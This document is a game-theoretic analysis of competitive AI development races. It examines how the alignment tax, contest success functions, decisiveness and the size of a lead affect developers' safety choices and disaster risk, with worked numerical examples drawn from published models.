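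*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most work that requires human thought. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, its chance rises above one half and the other's falls by the same amount.

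Suppose a cautious country has a 0.3 chance of winning against an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 0.7. This gain is worth 0.2 times the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If it exceeds the expected loss from the extra risk, both countries accelerate, although both would prefer mutual caution. If the expected loss is greater, mutual caution is also an equilibrium.

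This set-up is the same as our transfer when the teams are evenly matched and there are two levels of safety. A chance of 0.3 means that caution lowers a country's chance of winning by 40 per cent, from 0.5. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which caution affects who develops AGI but not when, because the probability that AGI arrives in a given round doesn't depend on what the countries choose.

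*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a more extreme transfer. When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the unsafe developer takes the whole final prize, however small its advantage in speed. If a disaster then occurs, the unsafe developer loses everything it has gained, but the prize goes to nobody rather than to the safe developer.

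In that model, a developer that ignores safety can also lose its customers. During the race, the two developers share a market worth 4 in each round, in proportion to their speed. If the unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, the safe one receives 1.6. But if customers find out that the other developer has ignored safety, they abandon its product and the safe developer receives all 4. If exposure is likely enough, safety could therefore raise a developer's income during the race, which would turn that part of the alignment tax into a subsidy.

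### A failed project, a delay or a lost market

In one version of the model, the chance of winning that a team loses by being careful does not pass to any rival. This version suits projects that can fail permanently. Suppose two laboratories each have funding for one attempt, and a careful design is less likely to work. If the laboratory that would have won fails and its rival has no working system either, the world stays as it was, and v depends on how much the teams like that world.

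A commercial market is closer to the transfer. Customers will usually buy another AI system if the careful firm's product is late or refuses too many requests. In the three-laboratory model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory that slows down loses part of its chance of commercial leadership to the others. The laboratories also race because each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates.

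Gan compares this race with a common rule that slows all three equally, which would extend the race from 18 months to 69. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest for leadership first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the rule. When it is 25 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the other cause first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65 per cent at the higher risk and 44 per cent at the lower. These figures depend on assumed risks, but they suggest that the prospect of losing the prize to a rival can drive much of the race.

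A delay is harder to classify, because the rival may or may not finish in the meantime. We can calculate how much of the lost chance of winning goes to the rival by using the patent race model in Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each firm has a constant rate of success, and the first to succeed wins. A firm's chance of winning by a given date is its share of the combined rate, multiplied by the chance that anyone has succeeded by then.

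Suppose two teams each succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year, and one of them halves its rate by taking precautions. We can apply Loury's formula to races with different deadlines:

| Deadline | Cautious team's chance, before and after | Share of the loss that goes to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.1% and 4.6% | 5% |
| 10 years | 43% and 26% | 49% |
| None | 50% and 33% | 100% |

If a team takes a precaution that lowers its chance of winning, a short deadline means its rival gains almost none of that lost chance, because the most likely result is that neither team succeeds. The rival gains all of it when there is no deadline, since someone always wins eventually. An agreement to stop development after a certain date could act as a deadline, and the same precaution would then help the rival less than it would in an open-ended race.

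Patent races of this kind are memoryless, so past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of success. Doraszelski (2003) points out that accumulated knowledge therefore has no strategic value. A team that stopped work for a year would resume with the same prospects. An AI developer that builds on its earlier models might instead fall further behind, so the table may understate the harm from a long delay.

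Delay can also change v. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress and greater patience both make pausing easier to sustain. Both would raise v in our formula, which leads to more safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. It argues that AGI developers have little reason to wait because the second to succeed would receive almost nothing. It contrasts this with research on patent races in which uncertainty leads both firms to wait.

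### Should the tax multiply the odds instead?

Arguably, a multiplier should apply to the odds of winning, because the two chances then always add up to 1 and no leftover probability needs to be assigned. Roussel and colleagues do this in their model of two states. With their lower level of uncertainty, pausing against a racing rival multiplies a state's odds by about 0.22. An evenly matched state's chance falls from 50 to 18 per cent, just over a third of its original value. A favourite's chance falls from 80 to 47 per cent, nearly three fifths of its original value. The same tax on the odds therefore removes a smaller share of a favourite's chance, while a win-probability tax removes the same share from everyone before any transfer.

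Multiplying the odds still raises the question of who gets the lost chance. It gives the same result as rerunning the race, with the same precautions, until someone wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a cautious attempt that fails can similarly pass the chance to the rival or carry it over to the next period.

If the race restarts, v changes from a fixed number to what a team expects from running the race again. That depends on the team's lead and on enmity, so both affect its choice of safety level again. With τ = 1 and e = 1, we calculate that evenly matched teams choose a safety level of two thirds, so the disaster risk is one third instead of zero. At these values, we also calculate that a larger lead lowers the risk instead of raising it.

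## Why does the rule that decides the winner matter as much as the tax?

Roussel and colleagues subtract the alignment tax from a state's capability, but a pause in their model multiplies a state's odds of winning by the same factor whether the state is ahead or behind. This is because of their contest function, the rule that decides the winner. With a different contest function, the same subtraction would reduce a weak state's odds by a larger proportion than a strong state's.

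### Differences and ratios

Most race models that leave room for luck use one of two contest functions. Call the teams' scores k₁ and k₂. In a difference-form contest,

odds that the first team wins = exp(m(k₁ − k₂))

In a ratio-form contest,

odds that the first team wins = (k₁ / k₂)ᵐ

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so odds of 4 mean a chance of 80 per cent. exp(y) means 2.718 raised to the power y. The parameter m, called decisiveness, is how strongly a small advantage in score raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, every race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win.

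Economists also call the difference form logistic or logit. They often call the ratio form a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study competition for political favours. The table gives the first team's chance of winning under each form when m = 1.

| Scores | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 67% |
| 11 and 10 | 73% | 52% |
| 20 and 10 | over 99.9% | 67% |
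| 1 and 0 | 73% | 100% |

In the difference form, a one-point lead gives a team the same chance of winning whether both teams' scores are low or high. In the ratio form, the same lead helps much less when both scores are high, because the chance of winning depends on how many times larger one score is than the other.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the ratio and difference forms because economists had studied only ratios. Hirshleifer's main complaint about the ratio form is that a side that commits nothing, as in the last row of the table, loses everything, however little its opponent commits. In the difference form, that side still has a 12 per cent chance of winning against an opponent that commits 100, if decisiveness is 0.02.

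The forms also differ in when extra effort adds most to a side's chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought that an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, and the difference form has this property. In a ratio contest with m = 3, that point comes earlier, when a side has 79 per cent of its opponent's strength and a one-in-three chance of winning.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. An AI race fits each form in one respect. Developers know little about their rivals' progress, which favours the difference form. But a team with no researchers and no computers should have no chance of winning, and only the ratio form gives that result.

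### What each form assumes

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derives both forms from axioms, which are properties a contest function might reasonably have. The key axiom is that the contest between any two players doesn't depend on the efforts of a third. Suppose three teams have scores of 1, 2 and 3 in a ratio contest with m = 1, so their chances of winning are one sixth, one third and one half. If the third team drops out, the second is still twice as likely to win as the first.

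The ratio and difference forms also differ in one axiom. In the ratio form, multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chances, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions*. In the difference form, adding the same amount to everyone's effort changes nobody's chances. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these properties scale invariance and translation invariance, and derives a family of rules that satisfy a mixture of the two.

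Under the axioms, the choice between the difference and ratio forms depends on how capability is measured. The difference form makes sense if the zero point of the capability scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. If zero means no capability and only the unit is arbitrary, the ratio form makes sense.

The choice of rule also implies an assumption about how luck affects the race. In the derivations that Jia and colleagues review, each contestant's performance combines effort with a random shock, and the best performance wins. Adding the shock to effort gives the difference form, and multiplying effort by the shock gives the ratio form, provided the shock follows a suitable distribution in each case. For example, a lucky discovery is additive if it adds five points to any model's benchmark score, and multiplicative if it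 makes any team's research 20 per cent more productive.

Research tournaments provide another reason to use ratios. Jia and colleagues describe a result by Baye and Hoppe, who study firms that each pay for a number of independent experiments. The firm with the best idea wins. If one laboratory runs 30 experiments and another runs 10, the first has a three in four chance of winning, the same probability that the ratio form gives with m = 1.

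### Which taxes multiply the odds?

In a difference-form contest with an additive tax, the first team's score is x₁ − τs₁ and its rival's is x₂ − τs₂. Putting these scores into the formula gives

odds = exp(m(x₁ − x₂)) × exp(−mτs₁) × exp(mτs₂)

The first factor is the team's odds of winning if neither side takes precautions. The team's own safety multiplies those odds by exp(−mτs₁), and its rival's safety raises them in the same way.

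In a ratio-form contest with a proportional tax, the scores are x₁(1 − τs₁) and x₂(1 − τs₂), so

odds = (x₁ / x₂)ᵐ × (1 − τs₁)ᵐ / (1 − τs₂)ᵐ

The team's own safety now multiplies its odds by (1 − τs₁)ᵐ. In both cases, the factor does not depend on capability, so strong and weak teams that take the same precautions lose the same share of their odds.

In the other two pairings, the size of the penalty depends on the team's capability. A proportional tax in a difference-form contest multiplies the odds by exp(−mτxs), so the penalty is heavier for a more capable team. An additive tax in a ratio-form contest multiplies them by (1 − τs/x)ᵐ, so the penalty is lighter for a more capable team. The table shows our calculations of these factors for m = 5, τ = 0.2 and s = 0.5.

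| Tax and contest | Factor for a team with x = 1 | Factor for a team with x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Proportional, difference | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Additive, ratio | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Proportional, ratio | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In a ratio contest, an additive tax favours the stronger laboratory. Suppose that safety work would use up five experiments at either of the laboratories with 30 and 10 experiments. If only the larger laboratory does this work, its odds fall from 3 to 2.5, a loss of one sixth. If only the smaller one does it, its odds fall from one third to one sixth, a loss of half. If safety work instead takes a tenth of a laboratory's experiments, whichever laboratory does it loses a tenth of its odds.

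The two pairings with a constant factor are closely related. Jia and colleagues note that replacing each score with its logarithm turns the ratio form into the difference form, just as it turned the proportional tax into a subtraction.

Suppose that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two teams' time horizons, which double with every 5 points on Epoch AI's index. A team 5 points ahead then has odds of 2 to 1, and if safety training lowers its score by 5 points, its odds fall to 1 to 1. This is an additive tax in a difference-form contest when capability is measured in points, and a proportional tax in a ratio-form contest when it is measured in hours. Both versions make the same predictions. The predictions would change if a modeller converted only the tax or only the rule that decides the winner, for instance by measuring the tax in points but deciding the winner by the difference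 in hours.

In the ratio-form model by Jensen and colleagues, performance is a constant times the computing power spent on it, raised to a power β. The odds of winning therefore depend on the ratio of the two developers' computing power, with β as the decisiveness. In one of their main examples, β is 0.5. By our calculation, a developer that pays a proportional tax by moving 20 per cent of its computing power from performance to safety then multiplies its odds by the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, whatever its size.

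### One condition for four races

In each pairing, a team at maximum enmity (e = 1) chooses the safety level that maximizes its payoff, which is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level.

Suppose the team raises its safety level by 1 per cent, say from 0.5 to 0.505. Each victory becomes worth 1 per cent more, so the change is worthwhile if the team's chance of winning falls by less than 1 per cent.

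Let h be the proportional fall in the team's odds per unit of safety, measured for a small change. If h is 5, raising safety by 0.01 cuts the odds by about 5 per cent. Raising safety by 1 per cent of its current level, s, cuts the odds by about s × h per cent.

The chance of winning falls by less than the odds do. If a favourite has an 80 per cent chance and its odds fall by 1 per cent, its chance falls by only 0.2 per cent of its value. For an outsider with a 20 per cent chance, the same fall in the odds removes 0.8 per cent. In general, the percentage fall in the chance is the percentage fall in the odds multiplied by the rival's chance of winning. The gain and loss from extra safety therefore balance when

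s × h × (rival's chance of winning) = 1

This condition is our own result, and it applies to all four pairings. If the left side is still below 1 at s = 1, the team chooses complete safety.

The pairings differ only in h. The last two columns show the safety level that two teams choose when m = 5 and τ = 0.8. Both teams have a capability of 1 in the first of these columns and 2 in the second.

| Tax and contest | h | Safety, both x = 1 | Safety, both x = 2 |
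|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | mτ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proportional, difference | mτx | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Additive, ratio | mτ / (x − τs) | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Proportional, ratio | mτ / (1 − τs) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With an additive tax and a difference-form contest, every team loses the same number of points for a given precaution, and each point a team loses lowers its odds of winning by the same proportion. So h is the same for every team and every safety level.

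If the tax is proportional but the contest still depends on the difference in capability, a more capable team gives up more points of capability for the same level of safety. Each point still affects the odds of winning as much as before, so safety reduces this team's odds more. When both teams double their capability, each takes half as much care, although neither has gained on the other.

With an additive tax and a ratio-form contest, a more capable team loses the same number of points for a given level of safety, but they are a smaller share of its score. Doubling both teams' capabilities therefore doubles the safety level in the table. Here h also rises as a team becomes safer, because each further point is taken from a smaller remaining score.

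With a proportional tax and a ratio-form contest, h again doesn't depend on capability, but it still rises with safety. For m = 5 and τ = 0.8, h is 4 for a team without precautions and 20 for a team close to complete safety, so the last precautions set a team back the most.

The contest function also determines whether both teams can be completely safe in equilibrium. Hirshleifer found that it similarly determines whether peace, where neither side spends anything on fighting, can last in a conflict. In one example, two sides compete for a prize worth 100 in a difference-form contest with a decisiveness of 0.04. Neither gains by fighting, so each keeps an expected 50. In a ratio-form contest peace can't last, because the smallest effort against an opponent who makes none raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent.

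In the AI race, two equally capable teams choose complete safety under the additive tax and the difference form whenever mτ is 2 or less. Under a proportional tax with τ = 1 and the ratio form, complete safety leaves a team with a score of zero, so a rival that cuts its safety even slightly would win for certain. It is therefore never an equilibrium for both teams to choose complete safety, however much luck matters. By our calculation, equally capable teams instead choose a safety level of 2/(m + 2), which is 0.8 at m = 0.5.

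Jia and colleagues warn that several models with the difference form have no equilibrium unless players randomise. This problem does not arise in the race because, in all four pairings, the left side of the condition keeps rising as a team becomes safer, so each team has exactly one best response to its rival.

### Are more decisive races more dangerous?

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race because they regard research as inherently random. They use a difference-form contest, in which the chance of winning depends on the size of the gap between rivals, because they think that gap matters. As evidence, they cite scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme, who put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared a rival would catch up.

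That is a good reason to reject a rule under which a tiny lead is as good as a large one. But it doesn't favour differences over ratios, since a rival that catches up closes the gap on either measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the logistic rule lacks decreasing returns to effort. They argue that this wouldn't change states' behaviour much because winning matters so much to them, and point out that the United States spent over 4 per cent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966.

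As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the model becomes the race Armstrong and colleagues describe. In the most extreme result of that race, equally capable teams take no precautions, because any precaution can make a team lose.

Luck softens that prediction. With the additive tax and the difference form, we calculate that two equally capable teams choose

safety = 2 / (mτe), with a maximum of 1

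With τ = 1 and e = 0.9, the level is 0.44 at m = 5, 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.11 at m = 20. Doubling the decisiveness has the same effect here as doubling the tax. So if two evenly matched developers cut corners, an observer could not tell from their behaviour whether the tax was high or the race was decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They prove that when states don't know their rivals' capabilities, disaster risk always rises with decisiveness, m, unless the risk is zero. This holds whether or not states know their own capability. For the case where capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher as m grows without limit than as m approaches zero. In their simulations of that case, risk rises sharply with m at first, then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

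A single race shows how risk can fall again. Suppose one team leads by 0.5, with τ = 1 and e = 1. The table gives our solutions to the condition above for different levels of decisiveness.

| Decisiveness m | Leader's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 36% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 31% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 11% | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.46 | 5% | 0.57 |
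| No luck | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |

At first, greater decisiveness makes corner-cutting more rewarding, and the leader gives up more than half of its precautions. The laggard cuts even more, and its safety level is only 0.06 at m = 20. Beyond that point, the leader has little left to gain from cutting corners, while the reckless laggard wins less and less often. Risk therefore falls, though it stays far above its level at m = 2.

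Emery-Xu and colleagues see the effect of decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then spent heavily on building a bomb and tested the first one in 1945, despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the test could ignite the atmosphere.

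The history fits their model but is weak evidence for it. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so the stakes rose at about the same time as scientists' confidence. Also, a high m corresponds to certainty that the stronger team will build the bomb first, which is different from certainty that a bomb is possible.

Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar ambiguity. They use a parameter σ (sigma) for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only how much luck affects which state wins, and 1/σ corresponds to m.

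They compare σ = 0.1 with σ = 0.2 (m = 10 and m = 5). We applied their formulas to two evenly matched states for which losing safely is worth nothing. At σ = 0.1, a state will keep to a mutual pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At σ = 0.2, the catastrophe needs to be only 0.76 times as bad. For a state to pause while its rival races, the catastrophe has to be 8.9 times as bad at σ = 0.1 but only 2.2 times as bad at σ = 0.2. Halving the decisiveness therefore makes a pause much easier to sustain, even though the states can choose only between pausing and racing.

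Decisiveness matters even when developers choose only how far to go. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop. Further progress by the leading firm raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is an upper limit on how far the technology can advance.

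In one of their examples, the firms' market shares follow the difference form. With their parameters, we calculate that the upper limit is a technology level of 1.0 when shares don't depend on technology and 3.5 when decisiveness is 1. The rate of disaster at the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.8 per unit of time.

Firms don't always go as far as a higher limit allows. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this example, both firms stop at the limit when decisiveness is moderate. When decisiveness exceeds about 1.8, one firm stops first and the other continues alone but also stops before the limit.

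## Does a larger lead make the race safer?

A larger lead makes the leader more likely to win, so it can take more precautions. But the laggard then has a reason to take fewer, and under some taxes the leader has to give up more for the same level of safety. Whether the net effect is to raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on the form of the tax and, even for the same gap, on whether the leader pulled ahead or the laggard fell back.

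### The leader's chance and the leader's cost

In the previous section, a team at maximum enmity raised its safety, s, until s × h × (rival's chance of winning) = 1, where h is the proportional fall in the team's odds per unit of safety. A larger lead lowers the laggard's chance of winning, so the leader's safety can rise. It also raises the leader's chance, so the laggard's safety falls.

A lead can also change h. In a difference-form contest, h is mτ under an additive tax and mτx under a proportional one, so a leader gives up more for safety as x grows only if the tax is proportional.

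To compare the two effects, take m = 5, τ = 0.5, e = 1 and a laggard with a capability of 1. If the leader's capability is also 1, h is 2.5 for both teams and each has an even chance of winning. Each chooses a safety level of 1/(2.5 × 0.5) = 0.8, so the disaster risk is 0.20 under both taxes.

Now raise the leader's capability to 1.1. The safety levels depend on the chances of winning, which depend in turn on the safety levels, so we need values that fit together. They do when the leader wins 54.1 per cent of the time. Under the additive tax, the steps are:

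- The leader's safety is 1/(2.5 × 0.459) = 0.87, and the laggard's is 1/(2.5 × 0.541) = 0.74.
- After the tax, the leader's score is 0.664 and the laggard's is 0.631. The gap of 0.033 gives the leader odds of exp(5 × 0.033) = 1.18, which is a chance of 54.1 per cent, as assumed.
- The leader wins and causes a disaster with probability 0.541 × 0.13 = 0.07. For the laggard, the probability is 0.459 × 0.26 = 0.12. The disaster risk is 0.19.

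Under the proportional tax, the leader's h is 2.75, so its safety is only 1/(2.75 × 0.459) = 0.79. Its score is still 0.664, because it takes fewer precautions but each one lowers its score by more. The laggard therefore faces the same score as before and makes the same choice. But the leader's victories now end in disaster 21 per cent of the time instead of 13, which brings the disaster risk to 0.23.

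The table gives our results for larger leads.

| Leader's capability | Additive: leader's safety | Additive: laggard's safety | Additive: risk | Proportional: leader's safety | Proportional: laggard's safety | Proportional: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
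| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Under the additive tax, risk falls with each increase in the lead. Under the proportional tax, it peaks at about 0.25 when the leader's capability is 1.3, and falls back to 0.20 only when the leader is almost 1.7 times as capable as the laggard.

A short formula explains why a small lead is harmful in one case and not in the other. Under the additive tax, as long as neither team is completely safe, the average safety of the winner is

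(leader's odds + 1 / leader's odds) / (mτ)

The sum in brackets is 2 when the odds are even and higher otherwise, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. But the sum rises slowly at first, reaching only 2.03 at odds of 1.18.

Under the proportional tax, with the laggard's capability at 1, the first term is divided by the leader's capability. When the leader's capability is 1.1, the sum is 1.18/1.1 + 0.85 = 1.92, which is less than 2. The extra safety tax applies in full as soon as the leader pulls ahead, while the benefit of a lopsided race builds up gradually. A small initial lead therefore always raises the risk in this pairing, unless a team is already completely safe.

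The rise in risk depends on luck. We calculate that the rise is less than a tenth of a percentage point at m = 20. With no luck, the laggard never wins, and a larger lead lowers the risk under both taxes.

### Pulling ahead or holding the rival back

So far the leader has advanced while the laggard stood still. Suppose instead that the leader stays at 1 and the laggard slips to 0.9. Under the additive tax, the risk is 0.19 in both cases, because only the gap matters. Under the proportional tax, the risk is 0.15 when the laggard slips, compared with 0.23 when the leader advances, because the laggard's tax for a given level of safety has fallen and the leader's has not risen.

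The contrast is much larger with a gap of 0.5. Capabilities of 1.5 and 1 give a risk of 0.24 under the proportional tax, while capabilities of 1 and 0.5 give a risk of zero because both teams choose complete safety. If the leader gains exactly what the laggard loses, putting them at 1.05 and 0.95, the risk is 0.19, slightly lower than in an even race. The increase in the table therefore comes from the leader's growth, not from the gap itself.

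A government can widen its developers' lead either by helping them or by hindering their rivals. Under an additive tax in a difference-form contest, the two policies have the same effect on risk if they produce the same gap, but under a proportional tax they can have opposite effects.

A ratio-form contest also changes the result. The next table shows the disaster risk in all four pairings, again for m = 5, τ = 0.5, e = 1 and a laggard at 1.

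| Tax and contest | Leader at 1 | Leader at 1.1 | Leader at 1.5 | Leader at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Proportional, difference | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Additive, ratio | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Proportional, ratio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

With a proportional tax and a ratio-form contest, the risk depends only on the ratio of the teams' capabilities, so a lead has the same effect whether the leader advanced or the laggard fell back. With an additive tax and the same contest, safety takes a smaller share of a stronger team's score, so the risk falls quickly as the leader advances. But if the leader stays at 1 and the laggard slips to 0.9, the risk rises from 0.43 to 0.44, because the tax takes a larger share of the laggard's score.

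The results differ again under the win-probability tax. A larger lead has no effect on the risk if the chance of winning that a careful team gives up goes to nobody, but it raises the risk if that chance goes to the rival.

The published model closest to the first row is by Emery-Xu and colleagues. If two states know each other's capabilities, a simulated race in this model is most dangerous when they are equally capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with the space race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government gave new priority to its delayed satellite project and had a satellite in orbit by January 1958.

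They illustrate a large, publicly known gap with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have not tried to catch up with the nuclear powers. The comparison is loose because treaty members also receive civilian technology and would face retaliation for starting a weapons programme. Either the technology or the threat of retaliation could keep a country out of the race even if the gap were small.

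### When a close race is the safer one

Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, if enmity is high and the laggard still has a reasonable chance of winning. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide when to use it, and there is no score from which to subtract a tax.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up. Each state also chooses whether to wait or to deploy any version of the technology up to its knowledge level. More advanced versions are more likely to win.

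The danger depends on how well the state understands what it deploys. The risk is highest under full implementation, where the state deploys the most advanced version it can build. Partial implementation, where it deploys a version one level below its knowledge, is safer. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and causes no disasters.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. After a harmless failure, the race continues. If both states deploy, the one with the more advanced version goes first. If their versions are equal, a coin toss decides which goes first. A win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1.

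In this model, a lead makes it easier to be safe. A leader at level 2 can use the level-1 version, which it understands well. A laggard at level 1 has no older version to fall back on, so it can only be safe by waiting.

In one of their examples, the disaster risk is 11 per cent for full implementation and 1 per cent for partial. Suppose an attempt with the level-1 version ends the race, in a win or a disaster, 14 per cent of the time. A laggard that tries it wins 3 per cent of the time, causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. A level-2 state using the same version wins 13 per cent of the time and causes a disaster 1 per cent of the time.

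The laggard's gamble can be rational even though it looks terrible. For simplicity, we assume that the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Winning would then raise its payoff by e, and a disaster would lower it by 1 − e.

- At e = 0.9, an attempt gains 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 and costs 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011, so the laggard tries.
- At e = 0.5, it gains 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 and costs 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055, so the laggard waits.

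The switch happens at an enmity of about 0.79. A laggard that catches up to level 2 can use the level-1 version at a 1 per cent risk, so it no longer needs the dangerous gamble.

We solved the full game for these numbers, with a 1 per cent chance of learning in each period. At e = 0.9, the probability of disaster is 41 per cent with a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1, but 7 per cent when both are at level 2. At e = 0.5, it is about 7 per cent in both cases, though very slightly higher in the tie. In this example, then, a frustrated laggard is far more dangerous than a close race.

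Stafford and colleagues prove a general version. Their result depends on the product of enmity and the chance that a level-1 attempt settles the race. If this product is at most twice the risk of partial implementation, everyone waits for level 3 and there is no disaster in either case. Above that, the tie is riskier than the gap until a second threshold, beyond which the gap is riskier. The proof requires a low risk from partial implementation, an intermediate risk from full implementation, and progress that is either slow enough or fast enough. When the game has several equilibria, they use the safest one, so these results are best cases. They report the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

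The laggard is also reckless in the additive example. With the leader at 2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.41, but it wins so rarely that its recklessness hardly matters. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the size of the rival's lead doesn't affect the chance that a laggard's attempt works, provided the rival hasn't already won. They call this assumption crucial and expect different behaviour in a race where the laggard gives up once the gap is large enough.

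The model of Stafford and colleagues also treats capability and knowledge of safety as the same thing. A state that catches up learns both how to build a stronger version and how to use the weaker one safely. In the main example, greater capability brings no knowledge of safety. A developer that caught up by buying more chips would fit the main example better, while one that caught up by understanding its systems better would fit their model.

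They stop short of recommending that other countries help a laggard catch up or a leader pull away. They suggest that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy, may work better.

### Pausing or racing

Roussel and colleagues also combine an additive tax with a difference-form contest, but each state in their model has only two options. It can pause, which is completely safe, or race at a safety level of 0.85, which adds 0.15 to its score.

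A state pauses if a catastrophe would be costly enough relative to the value of a safe victory, and the threshold depends on what its rival does. This divides the possible races into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable.
- In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
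- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

With a winner-takes-all prize and their lower level of uncertainty (m = 10), the thresholds simplify to

if the rival pauses: 5.18 × (rival's chance) − 1

if the rival races: 19.7 × (rival's chance) − 1

where the rival's chance is its probability of winning when both states pause. At parity, this is 0.5 for both states. With a lead of 0.3, which is twice what racing adds to a state's score, the laggard's chance is 0.047 and the frontrunner's is 0.953. The table gives the thresholds we calculate from these formulas.

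| Lead | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | pauses at any cost | pauses at any cost | 3.9 | 17.8 |

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. At parity, they are in the Trust world and can agree on a pause that eliminates the risk.

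With a lead of 0.1, the laggard races even if the frontrunner pauses. That lead is too small for the frontrunner to risk pausing, so it races too, and the disaster risk is 15 per cent. With a lead of 0.3, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races alone. The laggard wins 18 per cent of the time, so the risk falls to about 3 per cent.

When the lead is 0.3, the laggard wins 4.7 per cent of the time if it pauses. If it races, each victory is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, but it wins almost four times as often, so its expected payoff roughly doubles. An evenly matched state can't raise its chance of winning nearly fourfold, because it already wins half the time.

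A modest lead can therefore raise the risk under an additive tax too, when states have only two options and would have trusted each other at parity. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual race is the only stable outcome if a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 at parity, or less than 3.1 at a lead of 0.13. This complicates their statement that the temptation to cut corners peaks when states are neck and neck.

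For states that don't trust each other, however, parity is the worst position. A mutual race can persist up to a cost of 8.9 at parity, but only up to 3.2 at a lead of 0.13, because the frontrunner stops racing at that point.

Suppose the tax is proportional, so that racing adds 15 per cent to the score a state would have if it paused, instead of a fixed 0.15. If the laggard's paused score is 1 and the frontrunner's is 1.1, the frontrunner's threshold against a racing laggard rises from 4.3 to 4.7. The laggard's threshold for joining a pause stays at 2.8, because its boost is still 0.15. A pause becomes a little harder for the frontrunner, for the same reason that a modest lead raised the risk in the main example.

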